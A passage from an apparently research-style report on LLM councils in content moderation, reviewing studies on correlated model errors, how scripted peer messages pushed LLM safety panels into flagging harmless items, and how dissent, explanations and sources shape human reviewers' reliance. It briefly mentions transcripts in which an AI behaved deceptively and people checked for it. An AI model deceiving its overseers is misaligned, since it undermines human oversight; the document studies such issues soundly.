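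The errors of frontier and open-weight models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average. Adding a weaker model to a council might therefore produce more independent dissents, but most of them would be wrong. If a council's verdict is right 93.3% of the time, a small model is right 66% of the time (the average for the small models here), and their errors are unrelated, the small model will dissent from 66% of the wrong verdicts and 34% of the right ones. Because right verdicts are so much more common, only about one in eight of its dissents will be correct. A useful dissenter needs to be accurate as well as independent. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. When they combined six frontier models with five open-weight ones, the number of effective votes rose to 3.8, but the majority was right on 91.5% of pairs,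 less often than the majority of the three frontier models from different developers.

How reliable a unanimous vote is also depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on sets of academic questions. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% on the broader MMLU-Pro. On harder mathematics problems from OlympiadBench, unanimous answers were right 92.5% of the time. The paper's figures imply that accuracy fell to about 78% when exactly three models agreed and about 34% when fewer did, so a reviewer would have had good reason to distrust the verdicts in that last group. Few moderation questions have answers that can be checked as cleanly as a mathematics problem's, so those strong signals may not carry over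 to moderation.

Running the same council again is a poor way to check a unanimous verdict. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes panels that predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of something, such as a web page. Each panel consisted of 16 votes from one model, which together carried only as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Two panels with different prompts were both unanimous on 36 of the tests and made the same prediction on all 36. Yet across all the tests they shared, neither panel predicted the results much better than chance (kappa about 0.2). A second "16 to 0" would therefore show a moderator only that the models are consistent, though it might reasonably make the moderator feel sure of the verdict.

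### When every model reads the same misleading context

The models on a council can also make the same mistake because they all read something misleading just before voting. A platform might give every member the complaint that came with a post, a summary of the thread or the other members' opinions.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized open-weight models on six collections of safe and unsafe content. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading messages from simulated peers. The peers either all gave the wrong answer or, in the control condition, abstained. The panel wrongly flagged 43% of harmless items in the control condition and 100% when the peers were wrong. When the peers were wrong, the average model flagged 87.5% of harmless items, so the vote to flag a harmless item would usually have been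 5 to 1 or 6 to 0.

The share of harmful items the panel missed barely changed, from 6.3% to 7.7%, because most of the models were much more likely to accept a claim that an item was unsafe than a claim that it was safe. In a smaller test of four commercial models, one rarely adopted the wrong answer, while others often did. Hu and Qu used scripted messages, so the experiment doesn't measure how often misleading context causes errors in practice, but it does show that a near-unanimous vote may reflect one bad input. When each model judged alone, the same panel wrongly flagged only 22% of harmless items, which is a good reason to collect the votes before the models see each other's opinions.

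Discussion between the models also gives them shared context. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested groups of models on medical and general questions. In all seven tests, the level of agreement at the end of discussion separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A score based on how the agreement formed did best in six of the tests. For a council that discusses posts, the final tally may therefore be the least useful one to show the moderator.

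### When people would disagree too

Some of the errors that models seem to share may not be errors. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three models' judgments with the votes of people who had chosen between two chatbot answers. All three models disagreed with the person on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, but would have done so on only 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. However, only one person voted on each comparison. If that person preferred an answer that most readers would think worse, every competent model would disagree with the vote. When the researchers combined many votes to decide which of two chatbots was better, all three models reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of 23 pairs of chatbots.

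Kohli's labels are more reliable because each came from 100 people, but here too a verdict that differs from the label may not be clearly wrong. All nine models missed the majority answer on 51 items in the main task, and 36 of these were in the third of items that divided people most. On average, about 35% of people had chosen the models' answer, so such a verdict is wrong only in the sense that it sided with a large minority of people. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' shared errors, though. Even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

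Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether models disagree on the same texts that people disagree on. They took classification tasks, such as deciding whether a speech uses moral rhetoric, from 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen models and the three researchers independently labeled every text using the same written instructions.

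The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the three people as on texts that all three labeled the same way. The researchers measured disagreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that answered "yes". With 13 models, a unanimous vote scores 0, a 12 to 1 vote scores 0.14, and an 11 to 2 vote scores 0.26. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average score was 0.075 on texts that all three people labeled the same way and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Online workers who labeled some of the same texts also disagreed more on the ones that had divided the three people.

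This makes a split vote useful for finding difficult texts, but weaker evidence that the verdict is wrong. If two careful people read a post differently, a reviewer who rejects the verdict may be no more right than one who accepts it. The break-even calculation assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong, so it can't determine whether to show a dissent on such a post.

Results from moderation are similar but weaker. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five agents 1,000 items from a collection of possible hate speech. The agents all ran on the same model but were prompted to prioritize different things, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. How evenly they split had a correlation of 0.34 with how much human annotators disagreed, so it accounted for about 12% of the variation in human disagreement.

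A measure that also compared the agents' reasons had a higher correlation, at 0.41. Human disagreement was highest when agents gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions, at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 when both reasons and conclusions differed. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that agents that identify the same features of a post but weigh them differently may reveal a conflict of values, though missing context could produce the same pattern.

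Their study is less informative about a lone dissent, because it counts a 4 to 1 vote as agreement. The 762 disagreements among its 1,000 items were all 3 to 2 votes, which is hardly surprising because the prompts were designed to push the votes in different directions. The study also had no moderators, so it shows that disagreement can help a platform choose posts for human review, but not that seeing the disagreement helps people make better decisions about those posts.

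### A disputed post is not always a risky one

Sending every disputed post to a moderator may not be a good use of the moderator's time. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) separates disagreement among people from the risk of a harmful automatic decision. The study used about 143,000 online comments and treated the share of human raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was toxic. It assigned a penalty of 5 for leaving a toxic comment up, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for sending a comment to a person.

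Raters disagree most when half of them call a comment toxic. Leaving that comment up has an expected loss of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, while removing it has an expected loss of only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Human review also has a loss of 0.5, so the platform gains nothing by asking a person. If only one rater in six calls a comment toxic, the expected loss is 0.83 whether the platform leaves it up (5 × 1/6) or removes it (1 × 5/6). Review then reduces the loss by 0.33, even though most raters agree that the comment is harmless.

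Yadav tested one inexpensive model, not a council, and measured its uncertainty in two ways. The model's uncertainty across six questions about a comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, was a good predictor of which comments divided people, while its confidence in its main answer was no better than chance. For reducing costs, however, the confidence score worked better, and the six-question measure did little better than choosing comments at random. That advantage depended partly on how the model's errors happened to line up with the chosen costs, and the six-question measure failed to identify disputed posts in a second collection. The arithmetic doesn't depend on either of those results, and it also applies to a council if the council's splits mainly reveal posts that divide people.

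### What the reviewer should do with each kind of dissent

If the models disagree because one side has made a mistake, the moderator should look for the fact that would show which side is right. In the earlier example, where only one model recognized the insult as a line from a song, she can search for the lyrics, read the rest of the thread or ask someone who knows the slang. Once she has the answer, she can disregard the size of the majority.

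If all five models recognize the song but disagree about whether quoting the insult breaks the rule, more research into the post won't help. The moderator should check whether the platform's policy covers quotations and, if it doesn't, pass the question to the people who write the policy. The platform can then decide similar posts the same way, regardless of which moderator receives them.

Nakamura and colleagues found that better instructions can remove much of this disagreement. They took one task on which people had agreed poorly, wrote clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, although two of the older, smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. The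 researchers recommend sending people the texts on which capable models disagree, and revising the instructions until clarifying them further no longer helps.

Some posts will remain ambiguous even then. Nakamura and colleagues advise against forcing them into one category when calculating totals. If 200 of 1,000 posts clearly break a rule and another 100 are ambiguous, the platform can report that between 20% and 30% break it. The moderator still has to decide whether to remove each ambiguous post, but the platform shouldn't count her decision as an error merely because it differs from the council's verdict.

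## Do reviewers respond to the reasons for a dissent or to the count of votes?

Suppose four models vote to remove a post, one votes to leave it up, and the moderator changes her mind. The dissenting model's argument may have pointed out something she had missed, such as that an insult in the post is a line from a song. Or the disagreement alone may have made her trust the verdict less, in which case any argument, or none, would have had the same effect.

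If reviewers respond to the reasons for a dissent, seeing those reasons should help them reject wrong verdicts without making them reject many more right ones. If they respond to the disagreement itself, they should follow right and wrong verdicts less often by similar amounts. Lu and colleagues found the second pattern when people saw second opinions without reasons. Both explanations predict that result, because a vote without reasons gives people nothing to check. Telling them apart requires testing what people do when they also see the reasons.

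Showing that reasons change decisions isn't enough to support the first account, because a fluent argument could persuade reviewers whether or not it is correct. The dissent would then be a stronger cue, but it wouldn't help reviewers tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

In the fullest comparison, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. The correct label for each sentence was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. To help the participants, the researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain whether they supported each claim, and judge the whole sentence.

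This AI checker worked like a council whose members were all the same model. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left an average of 33 per sentence. Its verdict was the majority judgment, and its confidence was the share of outputs that agreed with that judgment. The main results concern 280 sentences on which its confidence was at most 62%, so at least 38% of the outputs dissented. The verdict was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

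Ten separate groups of online workers, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output:

- Search results, with a short extract from each page.
- Evidence, meaning word-for-word quotations that the AI had selected, always shown with the search results.
- Reasoning, which listed the claims and explained how the evidence bore on them.
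- The judgment, "accurate" or "inaccurate".
- Confidence, as a percentage and as low, medium or high.

One group saw only search results, and another saw search results with evidence. Six groups saw different combinations that included the reasoning, the judgment or the confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs without confidence figures, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The researchers used a model trained to predict human raters' preferences to choose the best output on each side. This group therefore saw a dissent with full reasons but no vote count.

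The table gives the accuracy of individual raters. The figures marked "about" were calculated for this report from the overall accuracies and regression estimates that Jain and colleagues give.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
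| One output with evidence, reasoning and judgment | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed outputs | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

Only the display of search results with evidence significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Accuracy with search results alone was 68.7%. A single output with evidence, reasoning and a judgment made raters much more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong (p < 0.001). This over-reliance persisted in a separate test in which raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

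The reasoning seems to have made the AI's judgment more persuasive, whether or not the judgment was correct. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw only its judgment were not significantly less accurate than unaided raters. The judgment alone lowered their log-odds of being correct on those sentences by at most 0.34, compared with 0.77 when raters also saw evidence and reasoning.

The confidence figure was the vote share among the checker's own outputs, so it tests the effect of the count. Raters who saw it with the full output learned that the AI's confidence was low. But they were right on 84% of the sentences that the AI got right, compared with 86% without the figure, and they still over-relied on the AI when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the judgment and the confidence also over-relied on the AI (p = 0.042). The researchers told raters to read the percentage as the likelihood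 that the AI was correct, so showing "3 votes to 2" instead might have had a different effect.

### What the opposing output changed

Comparing the last two rows of the table roughly shows the effect of displaying a dissent with reasons. Both groups rated the same sentences, but the second group also saw the case for the other side. Seeing it raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered accuracy by about 17 points when the AI was right. Because the AI was right more often than not, raters did about five points worse overall.

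By the break-even formula used earlier, such a dissent would improve accuracy only if more than about 55% of the verdicts were wrong (17 ÷ (17 + 14)), and here 39.5% were. The loss in accuracy may be partly due to chance, since Jain and colleagues compared each display with unaided rating but did not compare the two displays with each other. But there is no sign that the opposing reasons helped people see which side was right. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including one on fact-checking by Si and colleagues, in which contrasting explanations reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

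Raters who saw both outputs did no better than those who had no help. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the material, because this display had twice as much text as the next longest. They also note that they hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. However, raters spent longer on each sentence with every form of help than without it, so they probably read at least some of the material. The two arguments may instead have cancelled each other out, as opposing explanations appear to have done in Reingold and colleagues' experiment.

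These raters saw one argument for each answer, with no sign of which was the majority view, whereas a moderator who sees a 4 to 1 vote knows which side has more support. The raters may have treated the question as undecided, so the experiment could overstate how far a lone dissent would weaken a verdict. Gemini also wrote both arguments, and a different model might produce an objection that Gemini could not.

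### Evidence without a conclusion

Raters who saw search results and evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had to decide for themselves what the quotations showed. The quotations could also help when the AI misjudged a sentence, because it may have found the right page and then misread it.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the evidence would help a larger system, in which the AI decided when its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote of human raters decided the other sentences. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences in the collection. The combined system was right on 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence. Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

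The benefit disappeared once the raters had more experience. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full output, including judgment and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Perhaps experienced raters could find the same pages themselves, so the evidence saved them effort but added no new information.

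### When the model offers its two best answers

A dissent also gives the reviewer a second answer to consider. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the value of a second answer on harder and more varied questions, using the language model GPT-5-mini. The questions came from tests of logic, science, fact-finding and reading comprehension, and from transcripts that people had to check for suspicious behavior by an AI. The researchers chose questions the model was least confident about and reported results for 122 of them.

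The model gave its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. Forty-six online workers saw both before answering. The study compared their answers with those of unaided people who had answered the same questions, and each figure uses three responses per question.

| | Unaided | With two answers | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
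| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two rows to over-reliance, because the second gain wasn't statistically significant. But the fact that only one gain was significant doesn't show that the gains differ. A rough calculation for this report, based on the confidence intervals, gives a range of about −2 to 26 points for the difference between them.

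When the model was wrong, accuracy did not fall, whereas it did fall when Jain and colleagues showed a single output with its reasoning. Seeing a second answer might have kept people from being misled by the first, but unaided people got only 19.3% of these questions right, so accuracy had little room to fall. No group saw only the model's first answer, and everyone who received help saw explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the second answer from the effect of the reasons given for it.

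Participants still over-relied on the model somewhat, adopting a suggested answer 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes correct, while those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. Participants chose whether to adopt a suggestion, so this gap may partly reflect who knew more or which questions were easier.

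Xu and colleagues also examined individual questions, including those excluded from the accuracy figures. Among questions with at least one correct suggestion, most participants adopted a correct one on 24 and missed it on 20. On some of the logic and science questions they missed, the correct answer was often the second suggestion. The researchers think participants may have anchored on the first. If the same happens with a council, reviewers could give a dissent listed below the verdict less weight than its argument deserves.

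Suggestions tended to help when people could check them easily. Someone answering a question about a long story can look for the passage that supports a suggested answer, which is easier than searching the story without one. When checking was tedious, as with long nested logical expressions, people seemed to use wrong suggestions as a shortcut, sometimes accepting them on questions that unaided participants had answered correctly.

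The suspicious transcripts suggest how the two accounts might combine. In a few cases, people who might otherwise have dismissed an AI's behavior as harmless detected the deception after seeing the model's suggestion. Xu and colleagues think the warning made them look again. A dissenting vote could itself prompt the moderator to reread the post in the same way, and she would then find the reason there, even if the dissenting model had explained it badly.

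### Explanations persuade, while sources can be checked

In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the AI's reasoning also saw its judgment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied an answer's explanation and its sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

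The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

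Explanations mostly worked as persuasion, raising agreement by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, a significant difference (p = 0.002). We would expect this pattern if reviewers respond to reasons, but it came from links to other pages and not from Theta's own arguments.

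Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people opened a source on only about a quarter of the occasions when sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. People who click may be more careful anyway, so these figures don't measure the effect of reading a source. Some participants wrote that they distrusted answers without sources, so the presence of links was partly a cue to trust the answer.

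Explanations seem to have reduced the benefit of sources. When Theta was wrong, participants who saw only sources were right 31.8% of the time, compared with 23.1% for those who also saw an explanation. If the same applies to a dissent, a platform might do better to link to the song lyrics than to add a paragraph arguing that the insult is a quotation.

All of these explanations and sources supported the AI's answer, whereas a dissent argues against it. Still, if a fluent explanation makes people accept a wrong verdict more often, a fluent objection could make them reject a correct one.

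### Answers that contradict themselves

Inconsistency within a single answer can also be a kind of dissent. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One participant noticed inconsistent answers, said "I don't trust it as much", and gave a different answer from ChatGPT's. Another noticed that ChatGPT had given two dates for the first Tesla car, 2008 and 2006, then spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the correct answer. The first reaction fits the cue account, and the second fits the idea that disagreement prompts people to look for reasons.

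In the main experiment, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Some participants worked out that the real share was closer to half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't (p = 0.002).

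The Brazil example suggests that people used the content, but the experiment can't establish this. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and only three questions had them. Those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. No contradiction appeared alongside a correct answer, so contradictions might make people doubt correct answers just as much.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, added contradictions to both right and wrong answers. In their second study, 604 participants answered the same kind of questions with Theta's help. All the answers had explanations but no sources. In one version of an answer, Theta stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and later that diving there is banned.

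Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. The researchers left the interaction between correctness and consistency out of their analysis of agreement because they didn't expect participants to know the answers. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether contradictions made people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, the comparison that would distinguish the two accounts.

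The effect of contradictions also depended on what people had been told about language models. Before answering the questions, participants watched either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Overall agreement with Theta did not differ significantly between these groups. But contradictions lowered agreement most among people who had watched the "machines" video, which explained how language models generate text. Their agreement fell from 87% for consistent answers to 57% for contradictory ones.

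The effect of the same contradiction therefore depended on what people had learned about its source. This fits the cue account if the video led people to treat a contradiction as a sign of an unreliable machine. But Chen and colleagues suggest that the video may have made people more vigilant, so they may just have noticed more contradictions. In either case, how a platform describes its models to new moderators might change how they react to dissent. The effect could be smaller in practice, because half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves and participants answered the questions soon after watching the video.

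### Which account fits better

The results for dissent fit the cue account better, although the vote count seems to matter less than seeing an opposing argument. Raters in the fact-checking experiment barely reacted to a low confidence figure, but they relied on the AI much less when they saw a full argument for the other side. Their reliance fell by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong. The source of an objection may matter too, since participants in Reingold and colleagues' study reacted more to a dissenting model than to a two-sided explanation from one model.

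The evidence that reasons help reviewers comes mainly from material people could check for themselves. In separate experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, quotations and links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the AI's own explanation made them more willing to accept wrong answers. So reasons may well help a reviewer, but only if she can quickly check them against something other than the model's own output.

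These results suggest that a dissent is more useful to the moderator when it points to a specific piece of evidence. If she reads "The next reply names the song", she knows where to look and can dismiss the objection in seconds if the reply doesn't name a song. "The tone appears playful in context" may make her doubt the verdict without giving her a way to resolve that doubt. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of objection, so this advice is based on results for explanations and evidence in general.

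### An experiment that would separate them

A direct test would give reviewers the same posts and verdicts but vary how the dissent appears. Suppose the council wrongly decides that a post breaks the rule, because the insult in it is a song lyric. Researchers could randomly assign moderators to one of four displays:

- The verdict alone.
- The verdict and a bare dissent: "One model voted to leave the post up."
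- The same dissent with a sound reason: "The insult is a lyric, and the next reply names the song."
- The same dissent with an unsound reason: "The account is new, so the poster probably meant no harm."

The two reasons should be equally long and well written, so that any difference comes from their content. The possible explanations then predict different results on posts where the verdict is wrong.

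| If reviewers respond to | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The existence of a dissent | All three dissents lead to about the same number of overrides |
| Reasons that they check | The sound reason leads to the most overrides, and the unsound one to no more than the bare vote |
| Any fluent argument | Both reasons lead to more overrides than the bare vote, by similar amounts |

The experiment also needs posts on which the verdict is right, to test whether showing dissent turns moderators against correct verdicts. A dissent on such a post reaches the wrong conclusion, so its reason can't be fully sound, but researchers could vary how easily the moderator can find the flaw. One dissenter might claim that the next reply names a song when it doesn't, while another makes a vague claim about tone. If moderators check reasons, the first objection should mislead fewer of them than the second, or than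 a dissenting vote shown without a reason.

Such a study would need more wrong verdicts than the film-review experiments, which had only five each. Suppose moderators override half of the wrong verdicts when they see a bare dissent, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% when the dissent includes a sound reason. They would need about 75 moderators per display, each judging ten posts with wrong verdicts, if each person's decisions are only weakly correlated with one another (0.1 in this calculation). Recording whether the moderators open the thread or search for the lyrics would also help show whether they checked the reason or just believed it.

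## Do the findings hold for professional reviewers?

In most of the experiments described so far, paid online participants did an unfamiliar task for a short session. The moderator does the same job all day, is accountable for her decisions and works with the same five models for months. Each of these differences could change how she responds to a dissent.

Experience may make a professional moderator harder to sway, like the veterinary radiologists who rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing the AI's assessment. If she has to explain a bad removal to her manager, she may read a disputed post twice, or she may follow the majority because "four of the five models agreed" is an easy defence. After several weeks of reviewing 400 posts a day, she may stop reading the dissents.

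She could also learn which models to trust, which nobody can do in a session of 20 to 50 items. Suppose one model's dissents are right 43% of the time and another's 20%. By the usual statistical standards, she would need to know the outcome of about 60 dissents from each model to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. If each model dissents on 20 posts a day, that takes three days if she learns the right answer to every post. If she learns it for only one post in 50, such as through appeals, it takes 150 working days. Long experience with a council therefore helps only if the platform tells moderators how their decisions turned out.

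The closest evidence comes from professionals who saw something similar to a council's votes, such as a colleague's opinion or a forecast of how their colleagues would vote.

### Moderators who see how their colleagues would probably vote

Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a tool for the volunteer moderators of Reddit's discussion communities. One moderator usually decides each case, although an earlier audit found that moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. Venire uses a community's past decisions to predict how each of its moderators would rule on a reported comment. If it predicts a split, it recommends a panel, which decides by majority vote. Panel members can't see each other's votes until they have voted.

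The researchers began by interviewing eight moderators. Six thought the tool could reveal disagreements their teams were missing. One said of a typical decision that "very rarely are the other moderators going to even be aware of it". But five worried about the extra work, three worried about delays, and four thought moderators might never use the panels. Two of those four doubted that moderators would notice when they needed a second opinion. A button that reveals dissent on request has the same weakness.

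Koshy and colleagues then simulated panels using about 16,000 comments from a larger collection, which five people per comment had rated for toxicity. The simulation picked one rater's decision at random and added two more votes if the comment went to a panel, aiming to match the majority of all five raters. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels worked about as well as sending all of them when the tool chose comments on which the first rater contradicted its predicted majority. Choosing the comments on which the tool predicted the most disagreement did little to improve consistency.

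Arithmetic helps explain this result. If five raters split 4 to 1, one rater picked at random agrees with the majority 80% of the time, and any three of them will produce the majority's answer. If they split 3 to 2, one rater agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and three raters produce its answer 70% of the time. Using three raters instead of one therefore raises agreement with the majority by 20 percentage points on the less divisive comment and 10 on the more divisive one. For a platform with a council, this favors asking for more opinions when the moderator contradicts a clear majority of models, rather than whenever the models are closely split. But the simulation measured agreement with the majority of raters, and that majority could be misreading the rule.

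The tool did less well on a more realistic task, in which online workers applied a real rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to change their opinions. About 60% of comments had to go to panels to get nearly the full benefit. The tool and the workers themselves were each 62% accurate at predicting whether a comment would divide the workers. The published error rates imply that only about 39% of the comments were divisive, so always predicting agreement would have been almost as accurate, at about 61%.

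Finally, six moderators used the tool for about 20 minutes each while thinking aloud. They acted as new moderators on r/ChangeMyView and could see a chart of the predicted votes. Three said the predictions didn't sway their decision to remove or keep a comment, while five said the predictions affected whether they would start a panel. Moderators most often considered a panel when the predictions contradicted their own view. Four also used agreement as a reason not to start one.

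These moderators could ask a colleague, which participants in most of the experiments could not do. Those participants had to answer "accept" or "override", so they could respond to a dissent only by keeping or changing their answer. A study that records only the first decision would miss the benefit of consulting a colleague. If dissent mainly leads moderators to consult each other, a moderator who doubts a correct verdict takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time instead of making a mistake.

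The sessions can't show whether the predictions also influenced the moderators' own judgments, because Koshy and colleagues didn't compare the same comments with predictions shown and hidden. They accept that moderators may have been biased without realizing it. One moderator said that if they were unsure and the model was fairly certain, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". The chart also differed from a council's votes because a single model produced all the predictions. It forecast what human colleagues would decide, so a split showed predicted disagreement within the moderator's team, whereas a split among AI models could mean that some of them had misread the comment.

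### Experts who judge the cases that divide the models

A platform could use the council's disagreements to choose cases for experts without showing them the votes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a project that labels what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Two experienced educators wrote a codebook that defines 29 kinds of tutoring move. Six language models from six providers used its first version to label 6,595 things that tutors said. The researchers measured disagreement by how widely the six votes were spread across the possible labels.

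They then tried three ways of using the experts' time. In the first, an AI examined the disagreements and proposed changes to the codebook, which the experts edited. In the second, the experts answered AI-written questions about how to resolve recurring disputes. In the third, each expert labeled 60 disputed passages and explained the choices. An AI then used the answers or explanations to rewrite the codebook. The experts did not see the models' predictions while answering the questions or labeling the passages.

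The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models use it to label another 4,032 passages, then comparing the models' combined labels with the labels the experts had agreed on. The table shows the best result for each method.

| How the codebook was revised | Accuracy of the models' labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 53.4% | None |
| Experts edited proposed changes | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
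| Experts answered questions | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labeled disputed passages and gave reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts revised it themselves over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours, by their own estimate |

The last two rows overstate how much time the method saves. The experts labeled the disputed passages after they had finished the six-month project, so they already knew how to handle many difficult cases. Both also used the three methods in the same order and labeled the passages last, when they had the most practice. The test labels were their own earlier decisions, which favored any method that captured how these two people think.

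Even so, the disagreements were useful without the experts seeing the votes. A platform could do the same by asking moderators to judge split posts without the tally, then using their reasons to improve the models' instructions. He and colleagues also found that models from different providers disagreed much more than models from the same provider did. Telling models to imitate particular experts produced little variety.

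Labeling disputed passages worked best, but this doesn't show that hiding the predictions helped, because the experts didn't see the predictions when they answered questions either. Editing the proposed changes was a different task, and the experts spent only a third of the time on it. The researchers measured the models' accuracy, so the results don't show whether seeing the votes would have changed the experts' own labels.

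### When one radiologist can see another's opinion

Breast screening offers much larger samples. In many European programmes, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some programmes show the second reader the first reader's decision, and others hide it, which researchers call blinded reading. When the moderator sees the council's verdict before deciding, she is in a similar position to a second reader who has seen the first reader's decision.

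*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues of a Dutch screening programme that alternated monthly between hiding the first reader's opinion from the second reader and showing it. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the first opinion was hidden and 76% when it was visible, a statistically significant difference. For every 1,000 women, hiding it led to about 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found, or roughly four extra false alarms for each extra cancer, though the difference in cancers found could have been due to chance.

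Cooper and colleagues studied 1.1 million women in England, where a third reader or a group settled disagreements. When the first reader recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if the first opinion was hidden and 74.7% if it was visible. The disagreement rate was therefore 30.2% with the opinion hidden and 25.3% with it visible, so seeing the opinion may have removed about one in six of the disagreements that the programme relies on to catch mistakes.

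Seeing that the first reader had decided not to recall a woman had no such effect. Second readers recalled about 2.3% of these women either way. Perhaps seeing a recall makes readers search the image for a suspicious area, and they have nothing to look for when the first reader found none.

Hiding the first opinion increased recalls in the Netherlands, but was associated with slightly fewer in England (4.0% of women against 4.2%). This difference makes sense because independent readers disagree more often, and the Dutch programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, while the English one could decide not to. A platform that hides the council's verdict should therefore decide what happens when the moderator contradicts it. Hiding the verdict will probably increase removals if the platform removes a post whenever either the council or the moderator votes for removal, but it may not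 if a senior moderator settles disagreements.

Klompenhouwer's team later asked third readers to decide the Dutch cases on which the two readers had disagreed. With the first opinion hidden, recalls would have fallen from 3.3% to 2.2% of women, but the share of cancers caught would also have fallen from 83% to 76%. The third readers rejected many false alarms, along with some correct warnings that only one reader had given. They made these decisions outside normal practice, but the result suggests that professionals may not always recognize which dissents are right.

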